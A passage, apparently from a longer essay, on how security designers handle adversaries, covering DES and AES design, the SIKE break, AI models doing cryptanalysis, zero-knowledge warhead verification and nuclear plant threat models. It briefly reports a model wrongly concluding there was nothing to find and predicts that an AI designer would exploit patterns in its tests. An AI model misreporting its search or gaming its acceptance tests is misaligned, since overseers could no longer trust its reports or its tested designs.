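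The recipe takes two tries on average, and it works just as well when n has hundreds of digits. If factoring such numbers is infeasible, no box of this kind can exist. The argument holds whatever is inside the box, even a brilliant mathematician or an AI much cleverer than the cipher's designer.

Goldwasser and Micali noticed a gap in the proof, however. The recipe gives the box squares of random numbers, while people send messages in English, which make up a negligible share of all numbers. A box that could decrypt only English would break the cipher in practice without contradicting the proof, because it would be no use for factoring. It would give no answer if you started from a random number, and if you started from an English sentence, it would only return that sentence.

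Their own cipher closes the gap by encrypting one bit at a time. The receiver publishes n and a carefully chosen number y that isn't a square modulo n, meaning that no square leaves the same remainder as y when divided by n. The sender encrypts 0 as a random square and 1 as y times a random square. To read a bit, an attacker must tell squares from non-squares, which they assumed to be infeasible for anyone who doesn't know the prime factors of n.

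Suppose a program can nevertheless tell encryptions of 00 from encryptions of 11, printing "yes" for 90 per cent of the first and 30 per cent of the second. The message 01 differs from each by one bit. If the program prints "yes" for 80 per cent of encryptions of 01, most of the drop comes between 01 and 11, which differ only in the first bit. You can then test whether an unknown number is a square by putting it in first place, with a fresh encryption of 1 behind it, and guessing that it is a square if the program prints "yes" and a non-square otherwise. You will be right 80 per cent of the time for squares and 70 per cent for non-squares. Repeating the test, each time multiplying the unknown number by a fresh random square, makes you almost certain.

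This works for any two messages because you use whichever pair the program can tell apart. Physicists have since applied the same style of argument to inspecting nuclear warheads.

### Where knowledge of attacks comes back in

A reduction shows that a cipher is secure if the underlying problem is hard. Goldwasser and Micali acknowledged that nobody could prove any such problem hard. They relied on the fact that mathematicians had failed for centuries to solve some problems in number theory.

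Some encryption is provably as hard to break as a famous mathematical problem is to solve, but the evidence that the problem is hard is that people have tried to solve it and failed. The strength of that evidence depends on how many people tried, how skilled they were, and whether anyone who succeeded would have told others. The ciphers that protect most stored and transmitted data depend on this kind of evidence even more directly, because there is no proof that breaking them would require solving a famous problem. People trust them because experts have attacked them for years and failed.

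The Data Encryption Standard (DES) shows how much designers' knowledge of attacks can matter. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and computer. IBM developed DES around 1974, and it became a US standard in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round mixes half of the message with bits of the key and feeds the result through eight small lookup tables, called S-boxes, which each turn six bits into four.

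In 1990 and 1991 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a new way of attacking such ciphers. The attacker gets the target to encrypt two messages that differ in a way he has chosen. Both messages are combined with the same key bits, so the key cancels out when he compares them. He therefore knows the difference between the two inputs to a table without knowing either input. Tables turn some differences into others more often than chance would, and with luck he can follow a likely pattern of differences through all the rounds and work back to the key. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* describes attacks that could break versions of DES with up to eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to 15 rounds faster than by trying every key.

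The Data Encryption Standard, which has 16 rounds, held up surprisingly well against differential cryptanalysis. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains why. Coppersmith had been on IBM's design team, which knew about the method by 1974 and chose the standard's tables to resist it. For a given difference in the inputs, a table has 32 possible pairs, and the team allowed at most eight of them to lead to the same difference in the outputs. Each table that a pattern of differences passes through therefore multiplies the pattern's probability by at most 1/4. The team also arranged the wiring so that most patterns pass through an average of at least 1.6 tables per round. Over 16 rounds, such a pattern passes through at least 25.6 tables, so its probability is at most about 4 in 10¹⁶ if the tables are treated as independent, which they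 aren't quite.

This bound does not apply to one kind of pattern, which passes through three neighbouring tables in every second round and none in between. The team calculated the most likely pattern of this kind and arranged the tables to make its probability as small as they could, about 1 in 234 for every two rounds. The attacker needs it to hold six times over twelve rounds, which happens about once in 1.6 × 10¹⁴ attempts. Biham and Shamir's best attack requires that many chosen messages.

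This was a worst-case search that an AI could have done, but somebody first had to discover that differences were worth tracking. The team's protection was patchier against attacks it didn't know about. Mitsuru Matsui later found one, linear cryptanalysis, which approximates the tables by simple sums and needs less text than Biham and Shamir's method. IBM had some protection against it from a rule that no single output bit of a table be close to such a sum, but as far as Coppersmith could remember, IBM had not required this of combinations of output bits.

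IBM kept its design criteria secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed a powerful attack that worked against many other ciphers. A few people had already mastered this attack, but the public didn't learn of it for more than a decade. A lack of published attacks is weaker evidence that a cipher is secure when the best attackers have reasons to keep quiet.

Assumptions about attackers' computing power also became outdated. DES has a 56-bit key, which allows about 7 × 10¹⁶ possibilities. By 1993, a $1 million machine could find a key by brute force in an average of 3.5 hours, according to *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1993).

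Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen could draw on published attacks against the Data Encryption Standard when they designed its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). They built AES so that any pattern of differences passes through at least 25 tables in four rounds. Each table contributes a factor of at most 1/64, so no such pattern has a probability above 1 in 2¹⁵⁰. There are only 2¹²⁸ possible message blocks, so an attacker can't collect enough pairs to use one. Daemen and Rijmen proved a similar bound against linear cryptanalysis.

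These bounds cover the families of attack that cryptanalysts had already found. The best known attacks on shortened versions of AES use other ideas. According to *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), they take roughly 2¹⁶ steps for five rounds, 2⁴⁰ for six and 2¹⁰⁰ for seven. The standard version for 128-bit keys has ten rounds. The extra rounds are a safety margin against attacks that nobody can describe yet, and choosing how many to add requires judging how fast cryptanalysis improves.

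### A missing channel and a false assumption

In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that the time a device takes to decrypt can reveal its key. In some public-key systems, decryption is a long series of multiplications, and a simple program does an extra multiplication for every 1 in the key. Someone who times many decryptions can work out the key bit by bit. This didn't contradict any security proof, because the game used in the proofs gave the attacker ciphertexts but no timing information.

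Once people know that running time can leak a key, they can require that it not depend on the key. A designer can meet this requirement without thinking about attackers. But power consumption and radio emissions can also leak a key. The mathematics doesn't supply a complete list of such channels, because the list depends on how physical machines behave and where an attacker can put his instruments. Decisive technologies that operate in the physical world will probably have many more such channels than a cipher does.

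SIKE failed for a different reason. It was a candidate in the process the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses to select encryption that quantum computers can't break. Two people using SIKE agree on a shared key through secret maps between elliptic curves, a type of mathematical object. Each person publishes the curve their map leads to but keeps the map secret. SIKE's security depended on the belief that nobody could reconstruct the map.

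SIDH, the protocol underlying SIKE, dated from 2011. The attacks known before 2022 were either too slow or worked only against special variants (slides for *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, 2023). NIST moved SIKE into its fourth round on 5 July 2022. By the end of that month, Castryck and Decru had published a practical attack in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022). On 1 August, Sutherland reported in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (2022) that their first program broke the smallest proposed version in about an hour and the largest in about 20 hours. The revised paper reports breaking the smallest version in about ten minutes on a single processor core.

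To complete the exchange, the two parties must also publish where their secret maps send certain points, and the attack relies on this extra information. Onuki (2022), in *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について*, pointed out that the general problem of finding a map between two given curves remained unbroken. The attack broke the easier version, which includes the extra points. The designers had described the attacker's access correctly, but they were wrong that no feasible program could use it. Better mathematics would have revealed this mistake, but thinking about who might attack SIKE would not have helped.

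### AI systems as cryptanalysts

AI systems now do some of this mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, attacked HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had been through two years of expert review for NIST. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure that nobody had exploited, which reduced the estimated number of steps needed to break HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000. A post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), attributes the result to a much more thorough use of well-known tools, and describes the company's second result, on AES, as much less interesting.

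That second result speeds up the best attack of its type on seven-round AES by a factor of 200 to 800. It has no practical use, because the attacker would still need about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. In its first runs, the model concluded that it had found nothing because there was nothing easy to find. A researcher then told it to look for something worth publishing, and it found the improvement within days. This history is more relevant to a restricted designer than the speedup is, because it shows that an AI's report that it found no weaknesses may mean only that it stopped looking too early.

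Fluri and colleagues tested five models more systematically on 191 tasks. A separate program held the secret key and ran the security game, and the model had to submit a winning attack. The models broke between 65 and 86 per cent of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks, and between 6 and 12 of the 142 schemes for which the researchers knew of none. Two models independently found how to recover the full 128-bit key of a cipher called SpoC with two queries. Another attack exposed an error in the published security proof of a scheme called KINDI, so even a reduction that experts have read may be wrong.

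*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) argues that cryptanalysis is unusually suitable for AI because its goals are exact and its feedback is instant. Language models still tend to stall on harder problems without solvers and other tools. None of these tasks requires modeling what anyone wants or believes. But the models that did them had learned from huge amounts of human writing, so their success doesn't show that an AI kept ignorant of people would do as well.

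### What a restricted designer would need

Given a game, a computing budget and a hard problem, a restricted designer could probably invent a cipher and write the reduction. People could use software to check the proof line by line, which would guard against errors like the one in KINDI. The designer could also choose lookup tables as IBM did and attack its own designs. All of this is mathematical work, either worst-case search or proof.

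People would have to supply the security game, including every channel through which the attacker might learn something. They would also have to say how long the secrets must last, and therefore how much computing power the attacker might have by then.

It is less clear who should vouch for the hard problem. A fast designer could do more cryptanalysis in a month than people have done in decades, and discover families of attack that no human knows. But people would then have to trust its claims. When IBM kept its criteria secret, many outsiders suspected a hidden weakness, and they couldn't tell from the published tables that the criteria made the cipher stronger. Users of an AI's cipher would be in the same position if only the AI had studied the underlying problem. Checking an AI's claims can also be slow. Mythos took a week to find its AES attack, and two Anthropic researchers, who weren't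 experts in cryptography, took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

It is safer for people to choose the hard problem too, preferably one that independent experts have attacked for a long time. The cipher may then be slower or need longer keys than the best one the AI could have found.

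## How warhead inspection catches a host who cheats

A state that has agreed to dismantle a nuclear warhead could take apart a fake and keep the real one. Foreign inspectors can't look inside to check, because the design is secret. Past treaties counted missiles and bombers instead, which are much easier to see. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) note in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of warheads under an agreement with another. Researchers have tested methods for doing so only in simulations and laboratories.

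In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston prefer to compare each object with a reference warhead that the inspectors have good reason to believe is real. Inspectors could instead check a list of properties, such as whether the object contains at least 2 kilograms of plutonium, but the researchers object that a host who knows the thresholds also knows exactly which fakes will pass. If a warhead contains 4 kilograms, the host could remove almost half and still satisfy the inspectors.

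The inspectors mustn't see the images that go into this comparison. The traditional solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the object and shows only a green or red light. The host must be certain that the device doesn't leak anything, and the inspector must be certain that nobody has rigged the light. In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) doubt that one device can satisfy both, partly because whoever had it last could have tampered with it. In a 2014 paper in *Nature*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to compare warheads without recording the secret image.

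### How an image and its negative cancel out

To illustrate with marbles, suppose Alice wants to show Bob that two cups hold the same number without revealing that the number is 30. They agree that each of two buckets should end up with 100 marbles, and Alice secretly puts 70 in each. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket and then counts the marbles in both buckets. He finds 100 in each, as he would have if the cups had held 20 marbles each and the buckets 80.

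In the warhead protocol, bubbles take the place of the marbles. A generator fires neutrons with an energy of 14 million electronvolts, enough to get through heavy metal, and the thicker or denser parts of the object stop more of them. Behind the object stand glass tubes of gel full of tiny droplets. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, and the bubbles stay in the tube, so the host can load it in advance. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, describe how an inspection would go:

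1. The parties agree how many bubbles each tube should contain at the end, say 1,200. This is the number it would collect with nothing in front of it.
2. The host works out in private how many bubbles would form behind the warhead at each position, and preloads the tube with the rest. Where 500 would form, the tube gets 700. The host prepares one set of tubes per object for every angle and neutron energy that the inspector might choose.
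3. The inspector picks an angle and an energy, and decides at random which set goes with which object.
4. The parties expose all the objects to the beam, including the reference warhead, and each party monitors the beam with its own instrument.
5. They count the bubbles. If all the objects match, every tube contains about 1,200 and the image is flat.

The counts vary by chance, and this variation could also reveal the secret. A random count that averages 500 typically scatters by √500, or about 22. If the host could preload exactly 700 bubbles, the final count would scatter by 22 in this tube and by different amounts in others, so an inspector with enough measurements could work out how much the warhead lets through. But the preload also comes from neutrons and varies by chance, so the total scatters by √1,200, or about 35, in every tube.

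Cryptographers expect such a proof to have three properties. Completeness means that an honest host will very probably pass. Soundness means that a host with a fake will probably fail, whatever it does to deceive the inspector. Zero knowledge, which Goldwasser and Micali developed with Charles Rackoff in the 1980s, means that the inspector learns nothing except that the claim is true. She learns nothing more from the flat image because she could have produced it herself by drawing random numbers with an average of 1,200.

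Zero knowledge protects only a host that follows the rules. If a fake fails the test, the image isn't flat, and its features may reveal part of the design. Philippe and colleagues see this as a possible deterrent to cheating, but an honest mistake can reveal secrets in the same way. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) reviewed the protocol for Sandia National Laboratories in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*. They point out that if the beam never came on, the tubes would show the entire negative. Glaser and Goldston (2015) suggest a precaution in their slides *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. The parties photograph the tubes but don't develop the film yet. The host checks the tubes in private and then hands them over, and the inspector uses the photographs to make sure nobody has altered the tubes.

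### The odds of getting away with it

Suppose Alice's cups actually hold 30 and 40 marbles. If she puts 70 in each bucket, Bob will count 110 in one of them. Her best plan is to put 70 in one and 60 in the other, and hope Bob pairs the buckets with the cups the way she wants. Half the time he does, and both totals are 100. Otherwise he counts 90 and 110.

The host has to prepare the preloads before the inspector chooses, so it can do no better than guess the result of a coin toss. This is true regardless of what the fake contains or why the host made it. The set C of allowed countermeasures contains every combination of fakes and preloads, and the inspector doesn't need to predict which one the host will try.

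If each round uses new preloads and a new coin toss, a cheating host passes ten rounds with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so the inspector catches it about 99.9 per cent of the time. The chance that a host who passes is honest also depends on how likely the host was to cheat before the test, which the test can't establish.

The figure of one half is for two objects and a perfect measurement. Philippe and colleagues derive a more general limit. If there are n objects, including the reference, and the measurement misses a bad pairing with probability β, a cheating host passes a round with probability at most

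1/n + β(1 − 1/n).

The first term is the chance that the inspector happens to pair everything as the host hoped, and the second is the chance that she doesn't, but the measurement misses the cheating. With two objects and β = 0.1, the limit for a single round is 0.55, and ten rounds catch the host about 99.7 per cent of the time. With ten objects, the single-round limit falls to 0.19. With 26 objects and a perfect measurement, it is below 4 per cent.

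Most of the difficulty is in β. The proof assumes that any fake that differs significantly from a real warhead will probably fail at some combination of angle and energy, but the inspector may not pick that combination. Suppose she can choose among 20 combinations and the fake looks different in only one of them. If she picks at random, she will catch the host in one round out of 40 on average, and over ten rounds she will have only a 22 per cent chance of catching it. Physicists therefore need to look for fakes that resemble the warhead in as many combinations as possible. An AI could do this worst-case search through materials and shapes without modelling anyone in the host's government.

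Repeating the test also raises the chance of a false alarm against an honest host. If each object has a 1 per cent chance of failing by bad luck in each test, testing two objects ten times each produces at least one false alarm 18 per cent of the time. Cryptographers can repeat a digital test thousands of times, but Marleau and colleagues expect each warhead measurement to take between tens of minutes and hours. The parties would need to agree in advance on rules for retesting.

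### Simulations and laboratory tests

The 2014 paper relied on computer simulations, some of which Glaser and Goldston show in their slides. These simulations used 5,000 bubbles per detector. One simulated fake had lead rings instead of tungsten ones, and another was missing 543 grams of tungsten, 7 per cent of the total. Glaser and Goldston also simulated a slower beam, of about 300,000 electronvolts, to distinguish plutonium that was 93.7 per cent plutonium-239 from plutonium that was 81.2 per cent. The detectors in this simulation count only neutrons above 500,000 electronvolts, which come from fission rather than the beam. The number of these neutrons depends on the isotopes in the object.

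Philippe and colleagues built a small version at Princeton, with seven detectors and aluminium and steel cubes in place of warhead parts. They used one angle and one energy, and added up ten exposures to reach about 1,190 bubbles per detector. The genuine arrangement gave a flat image. Three of the four fakes (a mirror image, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing) gave results that chance would produce less than once in 10¹⁵ tries. The fourth had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, and chance would produce a result like that 1.3 per cent of the time. An inspector would have caught it with a 5 per cent threshold but missed it with a 1 per cent threshold. Higher bubble counts would help, because the difference between the objects grows in proportion to the count, while the scatter grows only with its square root.

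Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues proposed a rival method with X-rays in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016). Each isotope absorbs X-rays of specific energies. The beam passes through the warhead and hits a foil that contains some of the same isotopes in amounts that only the host knows. The foil absorbs some of the remaining X-rays at those energies and re-emits them, and a detector measures this emission. The reading depends on both the warhead and the foil, so the foil acts rather like a secret key. The inspector compares readings from the reference and the other object, both taken with the same foil.

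According to slides by Danagoulian, the simulated signal changed by 107 standard deviations when uranium-238 replaced the weapons-grade plutonium, and by 14.6 when lower-grade plutonium replaced it. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) report proof-of-concept experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*.

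Danagoulian's group also developed a version that uses slow neutrons, described in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019). Engel and Danagoulian acknowledge that an inspector could infer the combined mass of the warhead and the secret filter, which gives an upper limit on the warhead's mass. They would make that limit useless by putting 1 to 2 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium in the filter.

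In their latest experiment, Kowitt and colleagues replaced the digital electronics with about 500 ordinary components big enough to check one by one. Only 15 of these carry the raw signal. The circuit counts neutrons at one energy where uranium-235 absorbs them strongly and at another where it doesn't. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium, which stood in for the real warhead, and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. The difference is about six standard deviations. The team hasn't yet tried the circuit on plutonium or on a fake with the right materials in the wrong shape.

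Too many measurements may also reveal the design. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) simulates part of the MIT X-ray method without the secret foil. It reconstructs layered spheres, a crude model of a warhead, from 1,030 single-number readings, assuming that the object is symmetrical and its centre is known. The foil would presumably make this much harder, but it still seems wise for a treaty to limit the number of readings.

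### What the inspector still has to take on trust

A successful test shows only that the objects match. Marleau and colleagues note that the objects could all be equivalent to empty containers, so at least one has to be a warhead the inspector already trusts. The usual proposal is to take this warhead from a deployed missile she chooses and guard it from then on. The host might already have put a fake on that missile, so the Sandia reviewers suggest taking warheads from several missiles and testing whether they match each other.

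Suppose 40 of the host's 400 missiles carry fakes. The chance that five random picks are all fakes is less than 1 in 100,000. An AI that isn't allowed to model adversaries could do this calculation, but analysts would have to supply the number 40 by judging how many of its own missiles a government would secretly disarm. That number may be quite different if the government was about to retire the missiles anyway.

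Negotiators can write most of the protection against doctored instruments into the requirement. In the Princeton protocol, the inspector can take some of the detectors home to check them and have others exposed again after the test to confirm they work. She could also bring an object that should fail the test, although Marleau and colleagues warn that the failure might reveal part of the preload.

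The host has to be able to trust any equipment that the inspector brings. Kowitt and colleagues suggest that she supply n copies and let the host take apart all but two. They put the chance of undetected tampering at 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2 per cent for ten copies. But if she doctored exactly two copies, this is the chance that both are left intact. A single doctored copy among the ten would be left intact 20 per cent of the time. Comparing the two remaining copies might then expose false readings, but not necessarily a hidden recorder.

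Philippe and colleagues also have to assume that the inspector can't measure the slight radioactivity that neutrons leave in the detectors. This radioactivity could leak information in a way the proof doesn't cover, as the time a device takes to decrypt a message can. Finding such leaks takes knowledge of physics rather than of the other government.

A failed test is harder to interpret without judging the host. Marleau and colleagues point out that a host might fail on purpose, as a threat or to keep others guessing. They note that Saddam Hussein said he wanted his neighbours to think he had nuclear weapons. Other countries might also suspect the host and the inspector of colluding. The flat images wouldn't reassure those countries, since anyone could have made such images.

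Undeclared warheads are the most serious gap. A host with 1,000 warheads could declare 900 and hide 100, and all 900 would pass because they are real. More rounds of inspection wouldn't reveal the hidden 100. Glaser and Goldston call this problem very important but set it aside.

Checking a treaty declaration that "the host has no other warheads" could mean searching a whole country. Suppose the hidden warheads are in one of 5,000 suitable buildings, and the inspectors may visit 50. If they choose at random and the host can't move the warheads in time, they have a 1 per cent chance of finding them, however cleverly the host chose the building. To do better, they need evidence about this particular host, such as satellite pictures of trucks or a good idea of where its generals would feel safe hiding a reserve.

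In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry (2025) and Daniil Zhukov propose a different kind of check, in which each warhead has a "passport", a chain of sealed digital records of its movements and other changes. The host couldn't alter a record later, and it could prove that each change obeyed the treaty without revealing where the warhead was. The other side could ask the host to open selected records. This system would expose a host that rewrote its records, but not one that never made records for some of its warheads.

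Perry and Zhukov rely on each state having its own reasons to keep accurate inventory records. A state with false records could lose track of a weapon, and foreign intelligence services might notice the inconsistencies. These are plausible claims about how governments behave, but cryptography can't prove them, and a government that feared an attack might accept both risks.

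## How nuclear sites are guarded against a threat written down in advance

Since the late 1970s, the US government has given nuclear power companies a written description of the attackers their plants must withstand. This "design basis threat" is probably the closest existing equivalent of a finished threat model handed to an engineer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, writes the description using intelligence from other agencies. Each company then designs its defences, and the NRC tests them with mock attacks.

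The public version, *Purpose and scope* in the Code of Federal Regulations, describes well-trained attackers who may split into groups, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and have help from an employee. Plants must also withstand vehicle bombs on land or water, insider threats and cyber attacks. The NRC doesn't publish the details that engineers need most, such as the number of attackers and the size of the bombs.

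Nearly everything in this description is a capability. One exception is that the attackers are "willing to kill or be killed". An engineer can use even this without understanding why anyone would die for a cause, because it means the attackers don't need a way out.

### How analysts turn people into a list of capabilities

In 2021 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a guide to writing threat statements. Intelligence services, police and other bodies first pool what they know about possible attackers, including their motives, funding, skills and willingness to take risks. They then set aside groups that couldn't cause a serious release of radiation, and after that, groups that wouldn't want to. The IAEA urges caution with the second step because a capable group may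 only seem uninterested.

It also advises analysts not to exclude a group on the grounds that a plant's existing defences would stop it. If they excluded such a group, the design basis threat would no longer give the company a reason to keep those defences, and the company might remove them.

The analysts then sort the remaining groups into a few types. If one group has twenty members with little training and another has three experts, the statement shouldn't describe twenty experts, because the IAEA wants combinations of traits that one adversary could realistically have. As with the monitoring station's power reserve, combining all the extremes would be safer but more expensive.

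*Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, shows how much judgement goes into setting the number of attackers. The NRC's analysts chose a number within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They rejected a larger number partly because the authorities would be more likely to discover a larger group before it could attack. The analysts had to predict behaviour to make this choice, but the engineers receive only the resulting number.

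### Giving the guards enough time

A site's sensors must detect attackers early enough that the remaining barriers will delay them for longer than the guards need to respond.

Suppose attackers need 20 seconds to get past the outer fence, 40 to cross open ground, 90 to get through a building's door and 60 to get through an inner door to a vital pump. After an alarm, the guards need 180 seconds to check it and reach their positions. If the only sensor is on the building's door, the alarm sounds with 90 + 60 = 150 seconds left, and the guards arrive 30 seconds too late.

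A sensor on the outer fence would leave 210 seconds, which is enough. Adding a minute to the delay at the inner door would also work. But strengthening the outer fence wouldn't help if the sensor stayed on the building door, because the attackers would spend the extra time unnoticed.

In general, the requirement is that for every route p,

T(p) > R,

where T(p) is the delay remaining when a sensor first detects the attackers, and R is the guards' response time. A program can find the route with the smallest T(p) by worst-case search, given a map of the site and the time each barrier holds against the tools in the design basis threat.

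Sensors can also miss intruders. A second sensor just inside the fence would still leave 190 seconds after its alarm. If it and the fence sensor each work 90 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, at least one will work 99 per cent of the time. The sensor on the building door doesn't raise this figure, because its alarm comes too late.

Plants can plan for vehicle bombs in the same way. After the NRC increased the size of the bomb in 2003, plants added a second ring of barriers farther from the reactor. The necessary distance depends on the bomb and the buildings, not on who is driving.

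The NRC also had to decide what counts as success. Guards only have to keep attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment. They don't have to defeat the attackers, which might require offensive tactics that the law forbids private guards to use.

Even when the threat is written down in advance, someone involved in the design has to consider what attackers could do. Under the approach that the IAEA recommends considering for the most dangerous sites, each company works with the regulator to turn the design basis threat into attack scenarios, working out how attackers might combine their capabilities. Under the other main approach, the regulator writes the scenarios and prescribes the defences, and the company installs those defences without seeing any threat information.

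A restricted designer could handle scenarios that involve routes and barriers. Scenarios in which attackers deceive guards or recruit an employee raise the same problem as the stories a smuggler might tell. The designer could instead assume that any one employee might be working for the attackers and might turn violent. The industry estimated that defending against this would cost $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff. The NRC's commissioners allowed plants to make such an employee less likely through background checks, drug tests and psychological evaluations. They chose, at least in part, to have people judge employees' characters instead of paying for a design that didn't depend on those judgments.

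### Mock attacks as acceptance tests

In the mock attacks that GAO described, a professional team tries to reach equipment whose loss would release radiation. The team usually runs three exercises over three days, with lasers instead of bullets. It has to stay within the design basis threat but can think like an attacker. Afterwards, the engineers may only need a physical fact from the team, for example that a camera doesn't cover one stretch of fence. A restricted designer could use such facts as counterexamples without learning how the team thought of them.

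At one plant, GAO's staff watched some or all of the attackers enter the protected area in all three exercises. In two of them, guards left their outer positions once they had accounted for the number of attackers in the design basis threat, which left a gap in the perimeter. The company spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the NRC then concluded that the plant had defended itself adequately.

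The guards had treated a number chosen for planning as a fact about the attack. An AI could make the same mistake, for instance by designing an active shield that shuts down after destroying as many replicators as the threat model assumes. The shield would meet its requirement but couldn't stop one more replicator, and a test that stays within the threat model can't reveal this flaw. In 2006 the NRC had recently approved mock attacks that went beyond the design basis threat, but only for plants that volunteered and had clearly won their first two exercises.

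GAO also worried that guards could learn too much about the tests. An employee's gestures during a safety check may have revealed the attackers' targets, and the attacks tended to begin soon after the agreed start time. Exercises ended as soon as the guards won, so the inner defences often went untested. An AI designer is likely to be much better than a guard at exploiting clues and patterns in the tests, so its developers would have to keep the test attacks secret from it and vary them.

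### Who decides which attackers to leave out

The design basis threat has often grown after attacks. The NRC added a vehicle bomb after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant the same year. After the attacks of September 2001, it issued orders in April 2003 that increased the number of attackers, the range of weapons and the size of the bomb. In 2005 Congress told it to revise the public rule and consider 12 factors. According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), these included attackers with sophisticated knowledge of how a plant operates. The revision was also to cover boats and a vehicle bomb coordinated with another assault (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The final rule, *Design Basis Threat* (NRC, 2007), added requirements similar to those of the 2003 orders to the general regulations.

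GAO mainly criticized how the NRC prepared the 2003 orders. In January 2003, NRC analysts sent a draft to the industry and other interested parties while they were still studying the intelligence. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected that some sites had too little land to keep the proposed bomb at a safe distance. It also argued that defending against one of the weapons would cost $1 million to $7 million per site. The analysts reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and removed several weapons. The commissioners then removed two more weapons that the analysts thought attackers could plausibly use.

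NRC officials told GAO that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. They said they had consulted the industry during this analysis to save time after the 2001 attacks. GAO found that the process made it look as if the industry had changed the analysts' minds, though it didn't claim to have proved this. It noted that the analysts had made changes the industry wanted although the intelligence hadn't changed. The Department of Energy had similar intelligence on the number of attackers and on vehicle bombs, and its own design basis threat included weapons that the NRC left out.

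GAO recommended that a separate office handle the industry's comments and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for which threats private guards can't reasonably be expected to face. In its formal reply, NRC (2006) accepted the first recommendation but rejected the second because detailed criteria could restrict its legal authority too much.

GAO seems right about the criteria. One commissioner told its staff that he had supported including a weapon because defending against it was affordable. Cost is a sensible consideration when deciding how much protection to buy, but it doesn't affect which weapons attackers have. Without stated reasons, an engineer can't tell whether a weapon is missing from the threat model because attackers are unlikely to use it or because plants can't afford to stop it. A restricted designer would be even less able to tell. Its developers might also be tempted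 to remove countermeasures from the threat model until the AI could find a design that passed.

When the written threat leaves out attackers too capable for a plant's own guards, IAEA guidance gives the state the main responsibility for them. Since 1967, US regulations have exempted plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". According to NRC officials, the concern at the time was that Cuba might attack a plant in Florida. In 2003 the NRC also left attacks from the air mainly to the federal government.

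A nuclear plant can rely on the armed forces if an attack exceeds its design basis threat. A decisive technology might have no such backup, especially if governments need it because they can't find or stop dangerous AI projects by other means.

### The break-in at Y-12

The government can choose a good design basis threat and still fail to protect a site. On 28 July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which processes uranium for US nuclear weapons. They got through three fences and defaced the building that stores highly enriched uranium. According to *Y-12 Drops Ball on Security Upgrades* by the watchdog group POGO, 20 minutes passed before a guard came to investigate. Y-12 had planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

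*Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), by the Department of Energy's inspector general, found that the alarms worked but one guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another checked with a type of camera that the rules didn't allow for that purpose, and missed the intruders although they were in the picture. A fixed camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. Guards who heard hammering on the wall assumed it was maintenance workers. Meanwhile, official reports rated the site's security highly.

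These were mostly failures to meet existing requirements. Better intelligence about protesters wouldn't have gotten the camera repaired or made the guard look out. But the written rules also had gaps. The agency in charge of the site had set no deadline for repairing critical equipment. It had also left out an extra barrier during construction. Some officials blamed the budget for this, while another said it was reasonable given the building's other protections.

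Under the timing rule, the guards' response time was much longer than anyone had planned for. A designer could allow for some neglect by requiring the site to stay secure even with any one camera broken and any one guard failing to respond. Analysts would still have to decide how much neglect to assume, because many guards may ignore the same alarm once everyone is used to false ones.

The DOE Office of Inspector General later found that even the tests of improvements at Y-12 were vulnerable. An inspector found a copy of a test in a patrol vehicle the day before the guards were due to take it.

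### Drones, cyber attacks and AI

As of July 2026, the public US rule listed a cyber attack but didn't mention aircraft, drones or AI. In 2003 the NRC's analysts had advised against including infiltration by air because terrorists had made little use of it against fixed sites. That was reasonable given the record, but small drones have since become cheap and common. In its guide, the IAEA advises states to consider drones and attacks that combine hacking with a physical assault. The guide also covers hardware or software that attackers have compromised before delivery.

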